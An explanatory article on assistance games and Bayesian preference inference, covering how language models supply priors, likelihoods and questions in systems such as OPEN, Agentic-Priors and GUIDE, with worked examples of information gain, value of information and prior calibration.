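# Language models as priors and likelihoods in explicit preference inference

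## Assistance games, Bayesian preference inference and where a language model enters

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping someone without knowing exactly what they want. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but at the start only the human knows what that reward depends on. The machine must infer this from what the human says and does. Researchers developed the model in the 2010s, largely for robots. More recently, several groups have rebuilt it around language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots.

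A classical assistance game starts from a set of things the user might want, with a probability for each. An engineer can easily write these down for a robot that fetches one of five objects, but not for a request as open-ended as "plan my holiday". A language model can suggest plausible goals for almost any request and give a rough judgement of how plausible each one is, but on its own it tends to settle on one too early. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) traces many failures of language-model agents in long conversations to their not reliably tracking their uncertainty about what the user wants. Some designers therefore use the language model to propose and judge goals, and a separate piece of ordinary code, the explicit Bayesian layer, to store the probabilities, update them and pick the next question or action.

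### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. Take an assistant that cooks dinner for one person. The game then has these parts:

- $S$, the states of the world: what is in the fridge, what is on the stove.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot. Speaking can count as an action.
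- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- $\Theta$, the set of possible intents. One of them, $\theta$, is the true one: this person likes spicy food, say, and has a peanut allergy.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which both players receive and which depends on the intent.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior: how probable each starting state and intent is before anyone has acted.
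- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a state and an intent drawn at random from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees the intent. Each player then sees the other's actions, and both try to maximize the total reward.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, though teaching is not part of the definition, so the human's best move depends on how the robot will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that starts with every $\theta$ equally likely and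 assumes the human acts as if alone would learn from the two staples only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average guess would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. But if the human makes one paperclip and one staple, which together are worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

A full solution is therefore a pair of policies, one for each player. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair reduces to a problem with a single decision maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the decision maker has to infer it from observations. They also showed that all the robot needs to remember about the past is its current probabilities over $\theta$. The reduced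 problem is still hard because its imaginary decision maker has to choose, at every step, what the human would do under every possible intent. The number of options therefore grows exponentially with the number of intents. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor. In the larger games that this made solvable, the human did teach, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

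### Fixing the user's policy

Most practical systems fix a user model $\pi^{\text{user}}(a \mid s, \theta)$, the probability that a user with intent $\theta$ does or says $a$ in state $s$, and solve only for the assistant's actions. The human becomes part of the environment. The intent $\theta$ is the hidden part of the state and never changes. The user's words and acts are the observations, and the user model gives their probabilities. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this an assistance POMDP and credits the equivalence to a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues. Its solution is the best possible assistant for the user that the model describes.

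The assistant may still not help the real user. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misreads how people communicate can do badly with them. A fixed user model also leaves out the way the user and assistant adapt to each other in the paperclip example. If the model doesn't include teaching, the assistant will not recognise when the user is teaching it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how severe this problem can be in a small example. A human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. From the half-built state, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second allows it either at the side or on top. A human who wants the first shape places a block at the side. If the robot models the human as a competent builder working alone, it gives that placement probability 1 under the first shape and ½ under the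 second, so the odds in favour of the first shape only double. A robot that began with probability $b$ on the first shape ends at $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. The human has no move that prevents this, and making the modelled human more rational does not help.

The same block placement settles the question under the same prior if the robot's user model instead describes someone who picks moves partly to be understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this richer model lets the human convey any goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at first.

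### Bayes' rule for intents

Write $b_t(\theta)$ for the probability that the assistant gives to intent $\theta$ after $t$ user actions. Bayes' rule then says:

$$b_t(\theta) \;\propto\; P_0(\theta)\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi^{\text{user}}(a_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, \theta)$$

The first factor is the prior. The rest is the likelihood, the probability of everything the user did if $\theta$ is the true intent. Multiplying the two for every candidate intent and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

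Back to dinner. Suppose the assistant gives the peanut allergy a prior of 0.1, and the user says "no satay tonight". If the user model holds that an allergic person would say this with probability 0.6 and anyone else with probability 0.05, the posterior for the allergy is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or about 0.57. If the model holds instead that plenty of people are simply tired of satay, and puts the second number at 0.3, the posterior is only 0.18. And if the prior was zero, because nobody thought to include the allergy among the possible intents, the posterior stays at zero no matter what the user says. The set of intents with any probability at all is the support, and Bayes' rule cannot enlarge it. (Ma and colleagues drop the assumption of a set fixed in advance.)

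Where does the likelihood come from? The usual formula in robotics treats the user as noisily rational:

$$\pi^{\text{user}}(a \mid s, \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the long-run reward of action $a$ for someone with intent $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the user almost always picks the best one. This works tolerably when the actions are block placements, but the long-run reward of saying "something light, I think" is much less clear. This is one place where a language model could help.

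### Five places for a language model

There are two ways to get a probability from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it, and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's pieces gives the probability of the whole sentence. One can also ask the model in plain language how likely something is ("from 0 to 100, how likely is it that this user has an allergy?") and use the number it gives. The two methods can disagree. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that text probabilities often shift with typos and length, which have no bearing on what the user wants. Text probabilities can also differ between "peanut allergy" and "is allergic to peanuts", though both express the same intent.

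In an assistance game, a language model can do five jobs:

1. *Proposing intents.* Given "make me dinner", it lists things the user might want. This fixes the support.
2. *Weighting them.* It says how plausible each candidate is, either before any evidence (the prior) or in view of the whole conversation (the posterior).
3. *Scoring the user's words or acts.* It estimates how likely a user with a given intent would be to say or do what this user did. This is the likelihood. The same user model can also play the user, so that the assistant can try out a question before asking it.
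4. *Scoring outcomes.* It judges how good a finished dinner would be for someone with a given intent, which makes it the reward function.
5. *Proposing questions and actions.* It drafts the few options that the Bayesian layer then compares.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model for all five. They adapt the game to conversation by making the dialogue so far part of the state and subtracting from the reward a penalty for the user's effort in reading questions and writing answers. The work outside the language model is mostly bookkeeping and arithmetic: keeping the list of weighted intents, averaging rewards over it, and comparing the value of asking with the value of acting.

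The jobs are separable, and an error in each does different damage. A poor list of questions wastes an opportunity, whereas an intent missing from the first list can make it impossible to find the right action. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler problem in *BED-LLM*. If a language model generates an intent and then the answer a user with that intent would give, the resulting pairs follow a different joint distribution than if it generates the answer first and then the intent. The order would make no difference in a proper probability model, but with a language model the designer has to pick one, and Choudhury and colleagues found that the choice strongly affects how well the system works. They also found that the model's own prior typically puts most of its probability on a handful of hypotheses.

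The language model can also perform the update itself. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) append a question and a hypothetical answer to the conversation and ask the model to state the whole distribution over intents again. This is convenient, but the new probabilities are not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule.

### What a question is worth

Two measures dominate the choice of questions. The older in this line of work is expected information gain. The statistician Lindley introduced it in 1956 for experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It uses Shannon's entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has none. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$,

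$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[b(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[b(\theta \mid q, y)]\big]$$

In words, it is the present uncertainty about the intent minus the uncertainty that the assistant expects to have left once it hears the answer. The same quantity can be computed from the answers alone:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[p(y \mid q)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid q, \theta)]\big]$$

The second form is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the intent. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is very uncertain, with entropy 0.89. But it is nearly as uncertain once the person is known (0.88), so the question's information gain is about 0.01.

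Value of information is the other measure, and it counts reward. Dong and colleagues define it as the expected reward of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of the best action now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b(\cdot \mid q,y)}\,U(\theta, a)\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,U(\theta, a)$$

$U(\theta,a)$ is the reward of action $a$ for a user with intent $\theta$. The assistant subtracts a penalty for interrupting the user from the value of each question. If the best question's net value is above zero, the assistant asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

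The two measures can disagree completely. Say the assistant can ask which of two plates to use, the blue or the white. The user has one of them in mind, each with probability one half, but likes both equally and will enjoy dinner just as much on either. The answer removes 1 bit of uncertainty about what the user has in mind and changes the reward by nothing. (If the user had no plate in mind and would answer at random, the information gain would be zero as well, for the same reason as with the metal bands.)

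Now suppose the user has a peanut allergy with probability 0.1. The peanut dish is worth +1 to a user without the allergy and −20 to a user with it, while a safe dish is worth 0.5 to either. Without asking, the peanut dish has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the assistant cooks the safe dish and gets 0.5. If it asks, it learns with probability 0.9 that peanuts are fine and gets 1. Otherwise it cooks the safe dish and gets 0.5, so the expected reward from asking is 0.95. The answer provides only 0.47 bits of information but raises the expected reward by 0.45.

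| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which plate? (allergy at 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Allergy, probability 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.995 | 0.205 |
| Allergy, probability 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Allergy, probability 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show that the measures can move in opposite directions even for a single question. As the probability of the allergy rises to one half, the answer gets more informative but less useful, because the safe dish was the right choice anyway in more cases.

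*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking about an arrival deadline can help the agent choose, but asking which airline the user prefers cannot, even though the answer may reveal a good deal about the user.

So value of information is probably the right target for an assistant that has to act. Unlike information gain, though, it requires a designer or a language model to supply the −20. The formula also looks only one step ahead. The answer to "Is anyone joining you?" might not change the menu by itself, but a yes makes it worth asking what the guest can eat. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this point to earlier work on eliciting preferences and treats planning over several questions as essential to the task. Huang and colleagues add that the textbook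 definition assumes that whoever hears the answer makes the best possible use of it. A real agent may ignore the answer, which makes the question worthless, or misuse it, which makes asking harmful even when the question is no burden to the user.

### Uncertainty about the objective, and a learned prior

Designers want the assistant to stay uncertain about its objective because uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to defer to the human. An assistant that is sure of the user's intent assigns zero value of information to every question and has nothing to gain from letting the human overrule it. The point about overruling is a theorem in the off-switch game. In an assistance game, cautious behavior follows from the shared reward and the assistant's uncertainty about it, so designers don't have to add caution as a separate rule. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback,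 the dominant way of training chatbots, rewards single responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers.

All of that takes the prior $P_0$ as given. In the standard game, the prior is correct by definition because the user's intent is drawn from it. The human also knows the prior, and so can work out what the robot currently believes and how strongly to act to correct it. Neither condition holds when the prior comes from a language model. The model's probabilities depend on its training text and the wording of the prompt, but the actual user is not drawn from that distribution and cannot see the probabilities.

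Assistance games can be analysed without a known prior over preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows any sequence of preferences, provided it is fixed before play begins. The paper gives learning rules for the human and the assistant under which the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. But the guarantee covers many rounds of play and requires the assistant to see the reward after each one and the human to follow the prescribed rule, so it does not apply to someone who asks for dinner once.

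When $P_0$ is a learned model, the assistant can calculate correctly and still choose badly because the prior is wrong. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a peanut allergy for a kind of user among whom the true rate is 0.1, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.05. The assistant computes a value of information of about 0.02, so it doesn't ask and serves the peanut dish, expecting a reward of 0.98. The true average reward is −1.1, whereas asking first would have given an average of 0.90.

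## OPEN and Agentic-Priors: a language model feeding a standard choice model

The most cautious way to use a language model in preference inference is to keep it out of the likelihood, so the user model remains a standard statistical formula for how people choose between options. Before the first choice, the language model supplies the formula with a list of features that might matter to the user and, in some systems, a guess at how much each one matters. The intent $\theta$ is then a list of numerical weights, one per feature, and ordinary code maintains the probabilities over those weights.

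### Prompting alone

Earlier work had no such code. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the whole task. In its method, GATE (generative active task elicitation), GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question. After five minutes, it reads the transcript and predicts how the user would answer new cases.

They tried this with 388 people in three domains: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. Each participant answered open-ended questions, answered yes-or-no questions, judged concrete cases, or wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In 7 of 10 comparisons, predictions improved more over the five minutes with GPT-4's questions than with the paragraph, and participants generally found the questions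 no more demanding. This may be partly because people describe their own preferences badly. For example, one participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu.

GATE stores no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how informative a question is likely to be. Instead, GPT-4 writes one that looks informative. Li and colleagues suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), which all four of them co-wrote, adds one.

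### OPEN

Handa and colleagues call their system OPEN, for Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language. Its task is to predict which of two news articles a person would rather read. It works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that an article may or may not have, such as whether it discusses science, and orders them from most to least likely to interest readers.
2. The Bayesian layer gives each feature a weight with a normal prior centred on zero. Features higher on the list get a wider spread: for the feature in place $i$, the spread is proportional to $1.2 - 0.12i$.
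3. The Bayesian layer goes through every possible comparison between two imaginary articles with two features each and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. There are 45 such articles, and so 990 pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into a plain question and invents a headline and a one-sentence description for each side.
5. The user picks a side, and the Bayesian layer updates the weights.
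6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores each article on the ten features, and the Bayesian layer does the rest.

The likelihood in step 5 is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $\phi(a)$ lists the features of article $a$, a user with weights $\theta$ picks $a$ over $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\theta\cdot[\phi(a) - \phi(b)]\big)}$$

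This is the model of a noisily rational user from robotics, but with only two actions and a weighted sum of features instead of the long-run reward.

The posterior has no simple formula, so OPEN approximates it with a large sample of complete weight lists, which Handa and colleagues call personas. Suppose the user must choose between an article on science and cooking and one on sport and politics. A persona whose weights add up to 1.5 for the first article and 0.3 for the second would pick the first with probability 0.77, and a persona with the totals swapped would pick it with probability 0.23. If the user picks the first article, the odds of the first persona relative to the second rise by a factor of 3.3. OPEN then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted personas and draws a new sample from it.

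GPT-4's part in the prior is small. It decides which ten topics exist and how much people are likely to differ on each, but every weight starts at zero on average, so the prior takes no view on whether a reader likes science. The list itself is final. A reader who cares only about chess has no weight that could express this. (The formula for the spread may even remove a listed topic. If the count starts at one, the tenth feature gets a spread of zero, and no answer can ever give it any weight.)

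Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on native English speakers recruited through Prolific. They compared six combinations of questioner and predictor, with 39 to 48 participants for each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. The score added up the improvement in prediction accuracy from before the first answer over the course of the conversation, so earlier gains counted for more.

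OPEN's questions combined with its predictor scored highest. The score fell when GPT-4 made the predictions from answers to the same questions, and also when GPT-4 wrote its own comparisons and OPEN's predictor used the answers. People who saw bare feature lists instead of GPT-4's sentences were significantly worse at conveying what they liked. With GPT-4 as the predictor, GPT-4's open-ended questions did far better than any comparisons, but still not as well as the full OPEN system. One participant in the open-ended group complained that the chatbot missed much of the input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

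These results favour keeping explicit weights, but the score subtracts each method's starting accuracy. OPEN starts with no information about which article a reader will prefer, whereas GPT-4 may start with a decent guess and so have less room to improve. The study therefore measures how fast a system learns from answers and provides little evidence about the quality of a language model's prior.

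### Agentic-Priors: asking for trade-offs

Until the user makes a choice, an assistant has only its prior, which recommender-system researchers call the cold start problem. An informative prior needs a guess at the weights, and in *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) got one from a language model. They asked it for the mean and standard deviation of every weight in a linear statistical model, using 100 phrasings of the request, and mixed the answers into one prior. On their own data about urinary infections in people with dementia, this saved more than six months of collecting labels.

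Preference weights are harder to ask for because they have no natural units. The choice model shows why. In the multinomial logit, the standard formula in transport and marketing research, option $j$ has attributes $x_j$ (price, travel time and so on) and gives the user a utility of $\theta \cdot x_j$ plus a random term for everything the attributes leave out. With a particular bell-shaped distribution for the random term, the probability of choosing $j$ is

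$$P(j \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot x_j)}{\sum_l \exp(\theta \cdot x_l)}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the trade-offs unchanged but makes the predicted choices nearly certain. The size of a weight only has meaning relative to the random term, and neither a person nor a language model can judge that scale by intuition.

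Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, therefore ask for amounts of money. The language model reads a description of the choice and, optionally, a short profile of the user, and states what this user would pay to save an hour of travel or to have a hybrid car instead of a petrol one. Code then converts each amount $a_k$ into a weight:

$$\theta_k^{\text{raw}} = \delta_k\, c\, \frac{a_k}{u_k}, \qquad \mu_k = \theta_k^{\text{raw}}\,\frac{s_k}{s_{\text{price}}}$$

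The sign $\delta_k$ is −1 for things people pay to reduce, such as time, and +1 otherwise. The divisor $u_k$ converts units, for example from hours to minutes. The constant $c$ fixes the overall scale, and Arcanjo and colleagues set it to 1. The second formula puts all attributes on the same scale. In it, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of attribute $k$ across the options in the survey, and the code also divides each attribute by $s_k$. The weight on price is always −1, so a price one standard deviation higher lowers utility by 1.

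The results form the mean of the prior:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each weight has an independent normal prior centered on the language model's guess, with a shared standard deviation $\sigma$ that is 1 throughout. The language model is not used after this step. Each observed choice multiplies the prior by its logit probability, as in Bayes' rule for any intent.

### One Swissmetro traveller

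One of the datasets is a survey of Swiss intercity travellers, who chose between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground maglev. Arcanjo and colleagues include the prompt for a woman aged 39 to 54 who earns between 50,000 and 100,000 francs, commutes second class without luggage and pays her own fare. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Say the language model answers that she would pay 30 francs to save an hour. At equal time and cost, it puts the train at 5 francs worse than Swissmetro for her and the car at 10 francs better. Let the standard deviation be 50 francs for price and 60 minutes for travel time. The raw weight on time is −30/60 = −0.5 per minute, and its rescaled version is −0.5 × 60/50 = −0.6. At the mean of the prior, the conversion amounts to adding up everything in francs and dividing by −50:

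| Option | Fare (CHF) | Minutes | Time in CHF | Mode in CHF | Total | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 50 | 160 | 80 | +5 | 135 | −2.7 | 0.295 |
| Swissmetro | 70 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 110 | −2.2 | 0.486 |
| Car | 90 | 140 | 70 | −10 | 150 | −3.0 | 0.219 |

Now she takes the train. Low values of time make that choice more likely, so they gain probability. With every other weight held at its mean, the average of the posterior for the time weight moves from −0.6 to about −0.05, which corresponds to a value of time of about 2 francs an hour instead of 30. (In the full calculation the other weights absorb part of the surprise, so this one moves less.)

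That is a large change from one train ride, and it follows from the width of the prior. A price weight with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 has a 16 per cent chance of being positive, which would mean the customer prefers to pay more. An economist would find that implausible, but the width lets a few real choices outweigh the language model's estimate.

### Results on seven datasets

Besides Swissmetro, Arcanjo and colleagues used data on real trips in London (walking, cycling, public transport or driving), car purchases in the United States and in China, and choices between petrol and electric cars, among six-packs of beer, and among credit cards. The actual terms are disguised in the public credit-card data, so the language model rated each feature from −100 to 100 instead of naming a price. In each dataset, the researchers set aside 100 people for testing, held back three of each person's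 choices and revealed the others one at a time. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, with its reasoning switched off.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, before any choice is observed. The uninformed prior has the same spread but a mean of zero. "In context" means the language model reads the profile and predicts the choice directly. The hierarchical model, the usual method when data exist, uses the other people in the survey (here between 284 and 1,204) to learn average weights and how people vary around them.

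| Dataset | Uninformed | AutoElicit | In context | Agentic-Priors, no profile | Agentic-Priors, profile | Hierarchical model, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 44.1 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric | 48.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
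| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With a profile, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior everywhere, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swissmetro and the London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior does worse there than random guessing (35 and 25 per cent). It does worse because averaging over weights of either sign favours options with extreme attributes. Measured from random guessing, the two gains are about 28 and 37 points.

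Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on London trips, electric cars and beer, and less accurate on Swissmetro. There was no clear difference on the other three datasets. The 39-point gap on London trips is probably partly due to the set-up, because AutoElicit's original design leaves out how much someone likes each mode of transport in itself, which matters a lot when the options include walking and driving. In-context prediction was never significantly better than Agentic-Priors and was up to 18 points worse. It also made poorer use of new evidence on four datasets, where it was up to 17 points behind once both methods had seen the user's choices.

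But the head start lasted only one observed choice on London trips, electric cars and beer, after which the uninformed prior was just as accurate. On Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained at the end.

To estimate how many surveyed people such a prior is worth, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to surveys of different sizes and looked for the size at which those models began to predict better than the language model's prior. They measured this mainly in log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the option the user picked. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes, so it tests the size of the weights as well as their direction. By log-loss, the prior was worth about 6 surveyed people for Chinese cars, 7 for US cars, 10 for Swissmetro, 12 for credit cards, 18 for London trips and for electric cars, and 38 for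 beer. In accuracy, it was worth at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer. Even the low figures may overstate the prior's value, because models fitted to a handful of people are badly overconfident. On Chinese cars, the prior beat those models although its log-loss was no better than the uninformed prior's.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) got a similar figure in a different setting. They asked six language models for priors on 178 statistics about health, pay and company finance, and found that the priors were about as useful as five random data points.

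So for a product with no customers yet, the language model replaces a very small pilot survey, but a company that can interview 50 people should probably do that instead.

### Why the stated ranges were too narrow

Arcanjo and colleagues chose the spread $\sigma$ themselves, using 100 separate Swissmetro travellers, after two attempts to get it from the language model had failed. In one attempt they asked the model for a plausible range around each amount. In the other they asked for the amounts eight times and used the spread of the answers. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then log-loss, on Swissmetro:

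| Spread of the prior | Before any choice | After six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stated range | 66.5 / 0.883 | 70.1 / 0.842 |
| Stated range × 16 | 54.7 / 0.975 | 72.8 / 0.618 |
| Spread of eight answers | 70.1 / 0.821 | 72.1 / 0.765 |
| σ = 1 | 62.5 / 0.853 | 72.4 / 0.624 |

Before any choice is observed, the narrow priors do well, and one of them is the best in the table. But with the range as stated, six real choices hardly improve the log-loss. The researchers had to widen the range about 16-fold before the log-loss improved as fast as it did for the prior with $\sigma = 1$, and that made the log-loss before any choice much worse. In the commuter example, a prior one sixteenth as wide would lower her estimated value of time only from 30 francs to 29.86 after the train ride.

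This prior should account for both the model's possible error about the average commuter and the differences between commuters. A range that covers only uncertainty about the average leaves out those differences, which would remain even with a perfect survey. Repeating the question captures neither, because it measures how much the model's wording and sampling vary.

The 16-fold figure comes from one model and one dataset, but other studies have found that language models are overconfident even about averages. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics with 95 per cent intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated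 Prior* (2025), 95 per cent intervals from an adapted version of AutoElicit covered 49 per cent of the true correlations. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports that many of the suggested priors for predicting heart disease were overconfident.

AutoElicit shows the same fault in the choice data because it takes the spread of its prior from standard deviations supplied by the language model. On both car surveys and on credit cards, it was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the uninformed prior, but its log-loss was worse on all three. Its prior mostly had the direction of people's preferences right but put far too little uncertainty on their strength.

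Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, collected priors for regression weights from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The stated 95 per cent intervals covered anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of the true weights, so they are unreliable, but not always too narrow. The models did better on whether a factor raises or lowers the outcome than on how much. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors were nearly the same every time. They correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrases and the two companies' models. A designer who treats 20 such answers as independent therefore gets a narrower prior that is no more accurate.

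Recalibration works when there are true answers to calibrate against. Hobor and colleagues widened the intervals using questions with known answers and brought coverage close to 95 per cent in most cases. Zou and Liu used the data to set the width, which made a badly wrong prior about four times less harmful in their main test. But an assistant at cold start has no such data about its user. A wide spread fixed by hand is a crude substitute, and it can slow learning. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's means but used the hierarchical model's spread and correlations, learning was faster on every dataset except Swissmetro. For beer, accuracy after five choices rose from 73.6 to 78.4 per cent, matching the hierarchical model.

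Choudhury and colleagues found similar overconfidence when the hypotheses were sentences instead of numbers. An assistant this sure of what its user wants also has little reason to defer to the user.

### Knowledge of the task, not of the person

Arcanjo and colleagues reran everything with the profile replaced by a phrase such as "a US car buyer". Measured by log-loss, the prior was still worth about as many surveyed people on five of the seven datasets. Its worth fell from 10 people to 6 on Swissmetro and from 38 to 22 on beer. The language model contributes mostly general knowledge, such as that commuters pay to save time and card holders like low fees.

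The accuracy figures are more mixed. Adding the profile raised accuracy by 15 points on London trips, 8 on beer and 7 on Swissmetro. It lowered accuracy by 3 points on credit cards, a statistically significant drop, and made no significant difference on the three car datasets. The profiles that helped contain facts closely related to the choice. The London profile records whether someone has a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass, and the beer profile records how often the person buys beer and at what price. The credit-card profile has only age, gender and income.

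This seems to be mostly a limit of the profiles rather than a failure of the language model. The hierarchical model, which learned from hundreds of real people what a profile predicts, also gained little from it except on London trips and beer. Age and income don't reveal much about how someone trades one feature of a car against another. But on credit cards the hierarchical model at least did no worse with the profile, so there the language model probably inferred too much from it.

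For an assistance game, this means that the prior describes a typical user, and the assistant has to learn how this user differs from the user's own choices and answers. The width of the prior therefore matters more, because a narrow prior around the typical user gives too little weight to the evidence that would correct it.

The choice of language model made less difference. Seven other open-weight models, tested on up to three of the datasets, mostly came within a few points of Qwen3-32B in accuracy. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which produced implausibly large monetary amounts and had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on Swissmetro and US cars.

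### Free-text answers in GUIDE

OPEN and Agentic-Priors learn only from choices. Their choice models have no probability for a statement like "I can't stand losing money", though it would tell an investment adviser a great deal. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) adds a probability for such statements. It keeps 200 weighted guesses at the user's preference weights, much like OPEN's personas. When the user writes something, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) gives every preference dimension, such as risk tolerance, a signed score for how strongly the statement bears on it. Code turns the scores into a bounded bonus or penalty for each guess, so written statements and forced choices update the same posterior.

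Tiwari and colleagues call the result a quasi-likelihood. GUIDE's number has the right direction and a sensible limit on its strength, but it isn't a true likelihood because it doesn't come from a model of how people with given weights talk.

GUIDE also replaces the features OPEN's language model invents with dimensions tied to measured properties of the available investments. Tiwari and colleagues object that features invented from a description of the domain may not predict real decisions. GUIDE takes its prior from a survey of American investors. Its language model can propose new dimensions during the conversation if they correspond to measured properties, so the prior's support can grow.

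They tested GUIDE on five imaginary investors, played by Claude Sonnet 5, with 50 conversations each and 75 portfolios to choose from. Regret is the utility lost by recommending something other than the best portfolio:

| Turn | OPEN | GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

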